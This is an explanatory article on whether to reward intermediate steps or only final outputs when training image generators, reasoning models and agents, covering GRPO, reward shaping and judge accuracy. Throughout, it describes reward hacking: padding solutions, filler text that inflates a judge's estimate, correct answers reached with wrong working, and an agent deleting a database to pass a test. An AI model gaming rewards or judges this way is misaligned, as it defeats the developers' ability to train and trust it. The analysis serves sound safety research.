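# Judging intermediate steps or only final outputs when training generative AI

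## What intermediate states are and the ways to judge them

Most generative AI systems build a result in steps. An image generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time. A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives an answer. An AI agent acts, for example by opening a file or running a program, reads what comes back, and acts again. An intermediate state is anything such a system produces on the way to its final output, such as a half-denoised image, a line of working or an edited file. The sequence from start to finish is called a trajectory. When developers train these systems, they can score only the final output, which gives an outcome reward, or score a state or step along the way, which gives a process reward.

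The choice between judging steps and judging outputs became a topic in AI safety in 2022. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a lab working on machine learning to support reasoning, described a range of AI systems, from those optimised entirely for empirical performance to those whose components each do a job that people understand and have reason to trust. The essay favours the second kind because long-horizon work such as multi-decade forecasting yields almost no outcome data to train on, and because a capable enough system will eventually game whatever outcome measure it learns from. It also concedes that outcome training is hard to resist, since optimising a whole system end to end nearly always improves any single metric. A later Alignment Forum post, *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, notes that the writer Holden Karnofsky cited Ought's argument and said he got the idea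 mainly from the researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) brought the argument to a wider audience. It argued that rewarding each correct step trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, while rewarding answers may reinforce an unaligned process.

### Three kinds of step-by-step generation

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it produce many trajectories, scoring them, and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To apply this to generation, researchers describe generation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action in its current state, a new state follows, and a reward function assigns a number. The policy is the rule that picks the action. In practice, it is the neural network being trained.

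Suppose an image generator is given the prompt "two red apples on a blue plate" and takes ten denoising steps. By convention the numbering runs backwards, from pure noise x₁₀ to the finished picture x₀. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action as the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where a function scores x₀ on a measure such as compressed file size or predicted aesthetic rating. Splitting the process into steps is useful because nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model will produce a given finished image. Each denoising step, however, draws from a bell-shaped distribution with a known formula, so the training algorithm can make that step more or less likely. Ten steps is a realistic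 number, since *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained with ten and went back to forty for generating images afterwards.

Suppose a maths problem asks how much money a baker takes in after making 4 trays of 12 rolls, selling 30 at $2 each, and selling the rest at half price. A model might write five steps: 48 rolls in total; $60 from the first 30; 18 rolls left; $18 from those at $1 each; $78 altogether. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each written step as an action and all the text so far as what the policy observes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) uses a finer-grained version for reasoning models, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. In both versions, the reward is 1 if the last line gives $78 and 0 otherwise. Real trajectories are much longer, with about 500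 tokens for easy problems and more than 30,000 for some competition problems, according to Zhang.

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes on 29 February. It searches the code, opens the file that handles dates, edits a line, and runs the tests. One fails, so it makes another edit and runs them again. Each of these steps is an action. *AdaStep* (2026) uses the usual reward for such tasks, which is 0 before the final step and then 1 for success or 0 for failure. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) does the same for its tool-calling and coding tasks.

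The full state includes every file, installed package and running process, but the agent sees only what its commands print. Researchers call this a partially observable process. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates it with a text adventure: the agent goes south and reads that it is in front of a garden, while the rest of the game world stays hidden. Agent runs are also long. Zhang cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

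The older style of preference training for chatbots has no intermediate states to judge, because it treats the prompt as the only state and the entire response as one action, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains.

The intermediate states of the image, the maths solution and the bug fix differ a good deal in ways that matter for judging them, even though the three have nearly the same structure in theory.

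Intermediate states differ in whether a person can read them. The image at x₉ is mostly noise, and a reward model trained on finished images is poorly suited to scoring it. Researchers therefore often compute a preview, an estimate of the finished image from the noisy one. A language model's written reasoning is in ordinary language, although few people will read 20,000 tokens of it. An agent's commands are also readable, but seeing their effects may require inspecting the machine.

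Intermediate states also differ in whether they affect anything outside the model's output. A noisy image or a wrong line of algebra harms nobody. But if an agent deletes a database on its way to passing a test, the database is gone whatever the final score. This is a reason to judge an agent's steps even if doing so doesn't improve its final results.

The least obvious difference between intermediate states is how easily the system can change how a state looks without changing what it does. A half-denoised image leaves little room for this because the next step works from the image itself and there is no separate commentary to polish, though a generator might still learn faint patterns that a judge scores highly. Written reasoning leaves more room because a network can compute an answer internally in a way that its text does not explain. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier evidence that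 models optimised only for correct answers can reach them while showing incorrect working. Agents fall in between. The effect of a file edit depends on the edit itself, but the comments, commit message and reasoning around it could all change while the edit stays the same. Rewarding how that text reads can therefore change the text without changing the agent's behaviour.

### Reward models, GRPO and reward hacking

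A simple program can sometimes compute the reward by comparing a numerical answer with the correct one or by running tests. Where no such check exists, developers use a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. It commonly learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs.

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores complete answers, and a process reward model (PRM) scores individual steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that an ORM estimates whether an answer ends up correct, while a PRM estimates whether the reasoning steps are sound. It also describes the value function, which estimates how much reward remains to be earned from a given state. In practice, these categories overlap. Many ORMs are trained with the final answer's correctness label on every token, so they also produce scores for unfinished answers.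 These scores predict the outcome without checking the reasoning.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method that comes up most often in this literature. For each prompt, the model samples a group of outputs. Each output's advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected it was, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the model attempts the baker problem four times and gets it right twice, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right solution has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. The outcome version of GRPO gives every token in an output that output's advantage.

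Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In image generation, Liu, Liu and colleagues check for it by looking for cases where the reward rises while picture quality or variety declines.

### Four ways to reward the steps

Suppose one of the two correct solutions to the baker problem reached its answer by luck. In step 3 the model writes that 48 − 30 is 28, and in step 4 it writes that 28 rolls at $1 each bring in $18. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is still $78. The table shows four ways to score this solution. Its weights and probabilities are made up for illustration, including the model's 80% chance of getting the problem right at the start.

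| Step | Equal share | Unequal share | Chance of $78 after the step | Change in that chance | Own merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 12 = 48 rolls | +1 | +0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | right |
| 2. 30 × $2 = $60 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.85 | +0.05 | right |
| 3. 48 − 30 = 28 left | +1 | +1 | 0.10 | −0.75 | wrong |
| 4. 28 × $1 = $18 | +1 | +1.5 | 0.95 | +0.85 | wrong |
| 5. $60 + $18 = $78 | +1 | +1.5 | 1.00 | +0.05 | right |

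Outcome GRPO **shares the final score equally** among all steps, so the two blunders get the same credit as the sound steps. Training can still work because, over many samples, such blunders appear more often in wrong solutions and lose credit on average. But the signal is weak, and it gets weaker as the number of steps grows. Zhang roughly estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is about 100 times noisier than in a single-turn task. Choosing the right tool earns the same credit as tidying the output's format.

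**Sharing the final score unequally** means judging only the final output but giving some steps more credit than others. *AdaStep* does this for agents. For image generators, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes PCPO, which gives each denoising step credit in proportion to how strongly it moves the model's weights. Another method, G²RPO, adds randomness at only one step, so that differences between the finished images can be traced to that step.

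Equal and unequal sharing both calculate each step's credit from a judgment of the finished output alone. A developer can therefore adopt an elaborate scheme for step credit without any person or machine judging a half-finished image or a line of working, so better results from reweighting are no evidence that judging intermediate states helps.

**A predicted-outcome score** rates a state by the final result it is expected to lead to. In the table, each probability is a state's value, and the change from one row to the next is the step's advantage. One way to estimate the value after step 3 is to have the model finish the problem many times from there and count how often it reaches $78. Zhang describes a well-known system, Math-Shepherd, that labels a step correct when enough of these continuations succeed. This method checks only finished answers, but it produces a score for the unfinished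 state. Training a model to predict the value from the state takes less computation. With images, an ordinary reward model can score the preview. DenseGRPO, another method in the survey by Liu, He and Li, scores successive previews and credits each step with the improvement.

This kind of score is harder to get for agents, because feeding the old text back to the model does not restore the files and processes it was working with. Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from logs alone whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose an agent restarts a server exactly when a hidden cache is stale, which happens half the time, and every run succeeds. One possibility is that the stale runs would have failed without the restart, and that restarting would have been harmless in the others. Another is that the stale runs would have succeeded anyway, and that restarting would have made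 the others fail. The logs are the same in both cases, but always restarting, compared with never restarting, raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second. To tell the cases apart, someone has to restore the same starting state and try both actions, or bring in assumptions from outside the logs.

**An own-merit score** judges a step by itself, for example by whether an inference is valid or an action is permitted. The table shows how far this score can differ from a prediction of success. Step 4 is bad arithmetic, but it earns the largest advantage in the solution because it rescues the answer. A true but useless remark, such as that 48 is divisible by 6, would pass on merit without changing the chance of success. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes PRMs whose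 labels measure a step's expected contribution to the answer from those whose labels measure its local correctness.

Standards for judging a step on its own merits vary, and some partly consider the outcome. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labellers called a step neutral if it was reasonable and correct, and positive only if it also made progress towards the solution. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake and then counted everything after it as incorrect, so step 5 in the table would be marked incorrect along with steps 3 and 4.

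*LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and marks the first step that is not justified, even if what it states is true. This formal check is stricter than the standard in ProcessBench, a benchmark for step judges, which counts an unjustified step as wrong only if the gap makes the solution invalid. Formal checking can also reject a mathematically sound step, as in one LeanPRM example where the Lean line gave a library theorem's name in a form the installed version did not accept.

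It is less clear what it means to judge an agent's step on its own merit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that a single action is not clearly right or wrong in the way a step of mathematics is, and that PRMs for agents therefore estimate its correctness from eventual outcomes. The paper instead proposes having a program check each operation against a declared type, which specifies the kinds of input and output the operation allows. This check needs no step labels and avoids using a learned judge that the agent could fool. However, an operation can pass the check and still be the wrong thing to do.

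The difference between prediction and merit also complicates the safety argument from 2022. Zhang treats PRMs in general as a form of credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the final result. That description fits a PRM whose labels come from sampled continuations, but it fits one built on human verdicts less well, because a person can call an inference invalid without asking where it leads. A continuation-based PRM looks like process supervision because it scores every step, but its labels all come from final answers. It therefore sits near the outcome end of Ought's spectrum, and if the outcome measure can be gamed, so can its step scores.

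### Four uses of a judgement

Whichever way a judge scores a step, the score can serve different purposes, and the risks depend heavily on which.

When the judgement is used as a training reward, it changes the system being judged. Each update makes high-scoring steps more likely, including steps that score well only because the judge is mistaken. Which tokens a step's score affects depends on the algorithm. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a PRM scores every step and the scores are normalised across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so the opening line of a solution is rewarded partly for the steps that follow it.

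Developers can also use judgements to choose among candidates while the model's weights stay fixed. OpenAI tested its reward models this way, generating many solutions to each problem and keeping the one ranked highest. Selection can also happen before an output is complete. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps the three best-scoring partial paths at each stage of a search and ends with a single software test. Selection is still vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because the top scorer among a thousand candidates may be the one the judge overrates most, but the generator does not learn to produce more like it.

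Stopping or flagging a run needs only a threshold. The RLHF textbook describes flagging an answer if its score drops below a set level at any point. The equivalent for an agent is pausing before a risky command, which has to happen before the final result exists.

The remaining use of step judgments is to evaluate finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues took solutions with correct final answers and measured how many contained at least one wrong step. This measure would count the baker solution in the table as a failure, even though its final answer is correct.

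These uses can overlap. If a developer fine-tunes a model on its best-scoring outputs, the scores used for selection also shape training, and the same is true when flagged runs feed into the next round. But a judge that does well in one role may do badly in another. Liu, Xu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than ORMs at selecting solutions and guiding a search, provided the step scores are reliable. In reinforcement learning the advantage is less clear, because outcome rewards can do better and PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking due to their noisier signal. The same researchers also warn that a reward model's accuracy on standard tests may not match its performance in selection or in training. A developer who wants to use step scores as a reward therefore has to test them in that role.

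## Theory: when step rewards leave the goal unchanged

Some step rewards only change how fast a system learns, while others change which behaviour earns the most reward. Reinforcement learning researchers found this difference long before language models, in work on reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way to guide a learner towards a distant goal. In one well-known failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal. DeepMind (2020) describes a similar case in the boat-racing game Coast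 Runners, where a reward for hitting green blocks along the track led an agent to go in circles instead of finishing the race.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and proved which form avoids them. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions followed by the goal. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100, so the straight ride earns 97. If every forward move between positions also earns a bonus of 3 points, the straight ride earns 106, but going forward once and back once earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. With no discount or time limit, the agent can earn more by repeating that loop forever than by reaching the goal.

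The fix is to give each position a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for every move, forward or backward. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, a forward move still earns 2 points, but a backward move now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did without the shaping reward.

In general, the safe shaping reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

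F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, the added rewards over three steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the last potential minus the first remains. This is called a telescoping sum. With discounting, the same cancellation over T steps gives γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The theorem sets the potential of the final state to 0, although without discounting any constant would work, like the 9 in the bicycle example. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so no action can change it. The shaping reward therefore shifts the expected total of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

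Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, a designer who knew that a bicycle could not turn round could safely give three points for each forward move.

The theorem concerns only what training aims at, so a potential that leaves the goal unchanged can still be useless. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best achievable value of each state, because every shaped value is then zero, which makes learning easy. Parr (2024) warns in the lecture slides *Shaping* that a terrible potential slows learning and wastes exploration. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. Müller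 and Kudenko (2025) report in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that how much shaping helps depends on those initial estimates and on the task's own rewards.

### Rewarding gains in a predicted score

A score that predicts the final outcome can serve as a potential. Suppose an image generator takes three denoising steps. A reward model scores the preview at 0.20 before the first step, 0.50 after it and 0.45 after the second, and scores the finished picture at 0.80. Each step's gain is the change in score from before the step to after it.

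| Step | Score before | Score after | Own gain | Own gain plus later gains | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 | +0.35 | 0.80 |

The three gains sum to 0.60, which is the final score minus the starting one. An outcome reward credits each step with 0.80, including the second, which made the preview slightly worse. *DenseGRPO* (2026) and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* both train image generators on such gains.

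Here the gains replace the outcome reward, whereas in the theorem the shaping reward is added to it, but the arithmetic is the same. If the trainer gives a reward of 0.80 for the finished picture, sets the final potential to 0 and adds the shaping reward, the third step receives 0.80 + 0 − 0.45 = 0.35, as in the table. Preview scores also change as training updates the generator's weights, but each trajectory's gains still telescope if the trainer computes them all with one version of the generator. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that vary over time.

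Telescoping gives some protection against errors in scoring unfinished work, because those errors cancel in the total. If the preview after step 2 should have scored 0.65, the last two gains become +0.15 and +0.15, and the total is still 0.60. An error in the finished picture's score remains in the total. If the 0.80 should have been 0.60, the total is 0.20 too high, so training on gains keeps every flaw in the outcome reward.

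The protection is also easy to lose. If a trainer sets negative gains to zero, perhaps to avoid penalizing the generator, this trajectory receives a reward of 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. Falls in the score no longer cancel the reward from rises, so a trajectory whose score goes up and down repeatedly receives more total reward than one whose score rises steadily to the same picture, as in the bicycle problem.

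### Training each step on its own gain

The theorem applies when the system maximises its total reward. If a trainer instead credits each step only with its own gain, the result can be short-sighted. Suppose the preview at the start scores 0.5 and the generator can take either of two paths.

| Path | After step 1 | Finished picture | Own gain of step 1 | Own gain plus later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
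| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Path B might begin with a layout that looks muddled in the preview but leaves room for both apples. It gives the better picture and has the larger total gain. But the first step of path A looks better when each step is judged by its own gain, so training makes the generator less likely to start down path B. The second step of path B earns +0.5, but that credit only makes the second step more likely once the generator has already taken the first.

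Crediting each step with later gains as well as its own corrects the ranking. The sum of these gains equals the final reward minus the preview score just before the step, so each step in effect gets the outcome reward with a baseline subtracted. The preview's score for the step itself cancels out, and the preview helps only by reducing noise.

Own-step gains would also give the right ranking if the preview score equalled the true value, which is the average reward of the pictures the generator goes on to make from that point. After the first step, the true value is 0.6 on path A and 0.9 on path B. If the generator takes each path half the time, the value at the start is 0.75, so the gains, which are the advantages of the two steps, are −0.15 for A and +0.15 for B. The first calculation went wrong because it treated a preview's score as a value.

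Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe a range of options between the two extremes. Without discounting, their method credits a step with

own gain + λ × (next gain) + λ² × (the one after) + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the step's own gain counts, and the credit is unbiased only if the value estimates are exact. At λ = 1, all later gains count in full, and the credit is unbiased however bad the estimates are, but it is noisier. In the example, path B's first step earns −0.1 + 0.5λ and path A's earns 0.1, so training favours B only if λ is above 0.4. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the worse problem, because more samples reduce noise, but a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

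How much harm comes from ignoring later gains depends on how good the previews are. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* reports no significant improvement from including later gains, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so ignoring them did little visible harm in that test.

Written reasoning is more concerning because a step can change the judge's prediction without changing the answer. Suppose a judge puts the chance of a right answer at 0.5. The model writes a confident but empty paragraph, the judge's estimate rises to 0.8, and the answer turns out wrong and scores 0. The gains are +0.3 and −0.8. A plain attempt that leaves the estimate at 0.5 and then fails has gains of 0 and −0.5. Both total −0.5, so the filler has no advantage overall. But if training credits each step only with its own gain, the filler gets +0.3 and the answer gets the full −0.8, so training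 makes the filler more likely.

MONA, a training method for agents, deliberately uses short-sighted credit to keep them from learning multi-step schemes that their overseer would not approve of.

### Adding up own-merit scores

When each step is scored on its own merit, the scores don't cancel when added up, so a long wrong solution can earn more than a short correct one. Suppose a judge scores each line of a maths solution between 0 and 1 for soundness, and the trainer adds these scores to an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer. A correct solution with five steps at 0.9 earns 5 × 0.9 + 1 = 5.5. A wrong solution with twenty steps at 0.9, most of them padding such as restatements of the question, earns 18. Even seven such steps would earn more than the correct solution, at 6.3.

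The model can gain reward by padding even if the judge makes no mistakes, because each padded line may well deserve its 0.9. The model's text only grows, so it can't return to an earlier state as the bicycle did, but it can collect more reward by writing another harmless line. Parr describes a version of this problem from robot soccer, in which a robot rewarded for reaching the ball vibrates against it to touch it repeatedly and never tries to score. Researchers training reasoning models have seen padding in practice.

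Comparing outputs within a group does not remove the incentive to pad, because the process version of GRPO adds the scores of all later steps to each step's own score. If the group's step scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, each step scored 0.9 counts as +1. The first step then gets +5 in the five-step solution and +20 in the padded one.

Penalties instead favor short answers. If a sound step scores 0 and an unsound one −1, an extra step can't earn anything but can lose a point. A model that makes a mistake in 5% of its steps loses an average of 1 point over twenty steps, which cancels the reward for a right answer. A one-line guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right would earn more on average.

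Averaging the step scores removes the incentive to write more or fewer steps, but it can still change which approach is best. For example, a hard problem might have two approaches. One has rough-looking steps that average 0.4 and succeeds half the time, for an expected reward of 0.9 (0.4 + 0.5). The other has polished steps that average 0.95 and succeeds one time in ten, for an expected reward of 1.05 (0.95 + 0.1). Training would favour the second approach, even though it succeeds less often.

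A trainer could avoid all of this by treating the own-merit score as a potential and rewarding only changes in it, but the score would then not affect which behaviour is best. The baker solution with two cancelling mistakes would receive the same total reward as the sound one, since both start from the same problem and end at $78. That is fine if only the answer matters, but a developer who wants valid reasoning, or an agent that does not delete a database on its way to passing a test, needs to change the goal, which no potential-based reward can do.

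Such a developer has to put the preference into the goal itself and decide how much weight to give it. If passing the test earns 1 point, a penalty of more than 1 point for the deletion outweighs the gain. The theorem is therefore most useful for distinguishing two uses of step rewards. Step rewards should telescope if they are meant to help the system learn a goal that the outcome reward already captures. If they are meant to express something the outcome reward misses, they should not telescope, and the developer has to check what else they encourage.

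### Advantages and Q-functions as step rewards

Adding up predicted-outcome scores instead of the changes in them also causes problems. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved this for the Q-function, the expected reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following some policy. In practice, that policy is the one whose sampled continuations supply the labels. Jia and colleagues count Math-Shepherd among the systems that take this approach.

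Their counterexample is essentially a starting point and two rooms. The first move gives no reward and leads to either the left or the right room. In the left room, a good action gives a reward of 1 and a bad one gives 0. In the right room, a good action gives 2/3 and a bad one gives 1/2. The best plan is to go left and take the good action. The labelling policy goes left but takes the bad action in either room, so going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1/2 when each move is judged by how that policy would continue.

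| Plan | True reward | Sum of Q-scores | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A system that maximises the summed Q-scores goes right and scores a third of a point less than it could. The sum includes the 1/2 available in the right room twice, once for entering the room and again as part of the 2/3 for the good action there. The advantage is the Q-score minus the labelling policy's expected score before the action, so the good action in the right room adds only 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

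Jia and colleagues proved that maximising a labelling policy's advantages also maximises the true reward, even if the labelling policy is as poor as the one in the example. The expected sum of these advantages along the trained policy's trajectories equals the trained policy's expected reward minus the labelling policy's, and the labelling policy's expected reward is fixed. This is the shaping theorem with the labelling policy's value as the potential. When the action fully determines the next state, as when a model appends text, the advantage is exactly the step's reward plus the change in value. Work on rewarding progress in written reasoning uses advantages this way.

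The guarantee again applies only to the total. In the example, the first move's own advantage is 1/2 for going right and 0 for going left, so crediting each move with its own advantage alone would still train the system to go right. These advantages are correct for the labelling policy, but crediting moves this way requires values computed for the system's current policy. Once the system has learned the good action in the left room, that room's value under its current policy is 1, and re-estimated advantages are higher for going left.

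The counterexample proves that summed Q-scores can fail as a reward, but it doesn't show how often they do. It also doesn't rule out other uses of the same scores. When a search chooses among next steps from one state, the Q-function and the advantage rank them identically, because they differ only by that state's value.

### How much data each kind of supervision needs

The main theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* addresses a common argument for process supervision: scoring every step provides more information than scoring only the end, so a learner should need far fewer examples. Jia and colleagues compare two versions of a fixed dataset of H-step trajectories. The process version includes the true reward for every step, while the outcome version includes only the total reward for each trajectory.

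The method turns outcome data, which records only each trajectory's total reward, into process data, which records a reward for each step. It uses half of the trajectories to choose, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It uses this function to fill in step rewards for the other half, and can then run any algorithm designed for process data.

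The filled-in rewards could be wrong in ways that cancel. A function that overrates step 3 by 0.3 and underrates step 7 by 0.3 fits the totals, but it could give the wrong total for a new policy that takes only the first of those steps. The proof addresses this using states that many trajectories pass through. Suppose two openings lead to the same state and two endings follow from it. The data then contain all four combinations. If the errors cancel in every one, the two openings must have the same error, and so must the two endings. The errors therefore still cancel when one opening or ending is swapped for another, so the totals stay accurate for new policies that keep to well-visited states.

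This argument depends on coverage, meaning that the dataset contains enough examples of what the new policy will do. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by a number C. For every state and action, they divide how often the new policy reaches it by how often the data-collecting policy did, and C is the largest of these ratios. With n trajectories, the error in predicting the new policy's total reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

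H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Halving the error takes four times as much data. Methods that use process data also need an amount proportional to C, so the remaining difference is a power of H.

Jia and colleagues showed that the bound for outcome supervision can depend on C, whereas researchers had generally expected it to depend on the ratio for whole trajectories, which grows exponentially with length. Suppose the data-collecting policy goes left or right at random ten times and the new policy always goes left. The data-collecting policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten lefts, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024. But if earlier choices do not affect the state at each step, every state-and-left pair turns up half as often under the first policy as under the second, and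 C is only 2. Jia and colleagues concluded that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

This is less reassuring for language models, because the state is all the text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. By the tenth choice, reaching a given state requires nine particular earlier choices, and C is 1,024 again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that generate token by token, and say that their bounds help more in settings such as robotics. C is just as large for process supervision, so the two kinds of data remain comparable, but neither comes with a useful guarantee for long texts.

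For one algorithm, Jia and colleagues' guarantees for outcome and process data differ by a factor of H³ when the total reward can grow with the number of steps, H. That factor is 1,000 for ten steps and about 260,000 for an agent run of 64 turns. Both guarantees are upper bounds, and whether outcome supervision has to be that much worse is an open question.

A more basic limit is that the theorem defines process supervision as data containing the true reward for each step, and assumes that these rewards sum to the outcome. In the baker problem, where the only reward is 1 for reaching $78, the true step rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the process and outcome datasets contain the same information. A person who marks step 3 as wrong adds information that is in neither dataset. The mark may be a hint about which steps tend to lead to right answers, or a judgement that the reasoning is invalid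 whatever the final answer. A developer therefore cannot use the theorem to decide whether human step labels are worth paying for.

### Exploration, computation and faulty judges

Jia and colleagues' data result assumes that the data already exist. In reinforcement learning, a system usually has to find good trajectories itself, which changes the comparison. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that explores successfully with outcome rewards alone. The number of trajectories it needs grows with H³ and with coverability, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover everything any policy might do.

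They also prove that some problems are far harder without step rewards, even when step and outcome rewards describe the same goal. In one such problem, which has only two steps, the learner knows in advance how actions change the state but must learn a reward that depends on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, the data needed grows roughly with d², so doubling d roughly quadruples it. With outcome rewards alone, the data needed grows exponentially in d, which can make the problem practically unlearnable.

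The method that worked on fixed data can fail here. Chen and colleagues show that if a learner first fits a reward model to the totals and then uses that model to decide where to explore, a wrong model can keep it in regions where it gathers no data that would correct the model. In the worst case, the learner never finds a good policy. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and values together.

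These results cover the number of examples needed but not the amount of computation. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues solves a nested optimisation problem at every round, which they describe as computationally inefficient, although they offer a simpler version for settings where actions have deterministic effects. Estimating advantages also takes a lot of computation. If a trainer uses eight continuations to estimate the value after each of five steps, it has to generate 40 partial solutions for every solution it scores. Avoiding this computation can justify a trained step judge even if outcome data would in principle be enough.

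The theorems about data also assume that rewards are correct on average, but real judges make systematic mistakes that training can exploit. Telescoping cancels a judge's mistakes about intermediate states if the trainer counts later gains in full. It does not protect against a judge's mistakes when the trainer uses own-step gains, adds up own-merit scores, or relies on a faulty judge for the final result.

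## Tests of how well unfinished work can be judged

Researchers can measure how often a judge is wrong about unfinished work without training a generator on its scores. They have the judge score half-made images, lines of reasoning or agent actions from a fixed generator. They then compare predicted-outcome scores with the finished results, and own-merit scores with people's verdicts on each step. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

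### Half-finished images

An image generator settles the broad layout first and adds fine detail later, so an early preview looks blurry even if the finished picture will be sharp. Yu, Song and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, found that this misleads reward models trained only on finished pictures. These models give higher scores to images with crisp detail and strong edges. Previews that already have these features tend to be simple and cartoonish, so the models rank them above softer previews that would have become much richer pictures.

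Yu and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev to generate 20 pictures for each of 100 prompts, with 35 steps per picture. They then compared the ranking of the previews with the ranking of the finished pictures. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also measured recall, which is how often the best finished picture was near the top of the preview ranking. They averaged recall over cut-offs from the top 10% to the top 90%, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

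| Preview taken after | τ, ordinary judge | τ, after NARF | Recall, ordinary judge | Recall, after NARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0.258 | 0.410 | 0.712 | 0.812 |
| 14 steps | 0.521 | 0.645 | 0.863 | 0.922 |
| 21 steps | 0.693 | 0.736 | 0.944 | 0.962 |

After 7 steps, the ordinary judge had a τ of 0.258, which means it put about 63% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. After 21 steps, it got about 85% right.

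The team proposed a repair called noise-aware reward fine-tuning (NARF). They ran the generator to the end, scored the finished picture with the ordinary reward model, and trained a copy of that reward model to give the same score to previews from earlier in the run. Training began with late, nearly clean previews and moved back to noisier ones. It used 5,000 prompts with four pictures each and no new human labels. The fine-tuned model also worked better on generators that had supplied none of its training pictures. For SDXL, an older generator, τ after 7 steps rose from 0.274 to 0.361.

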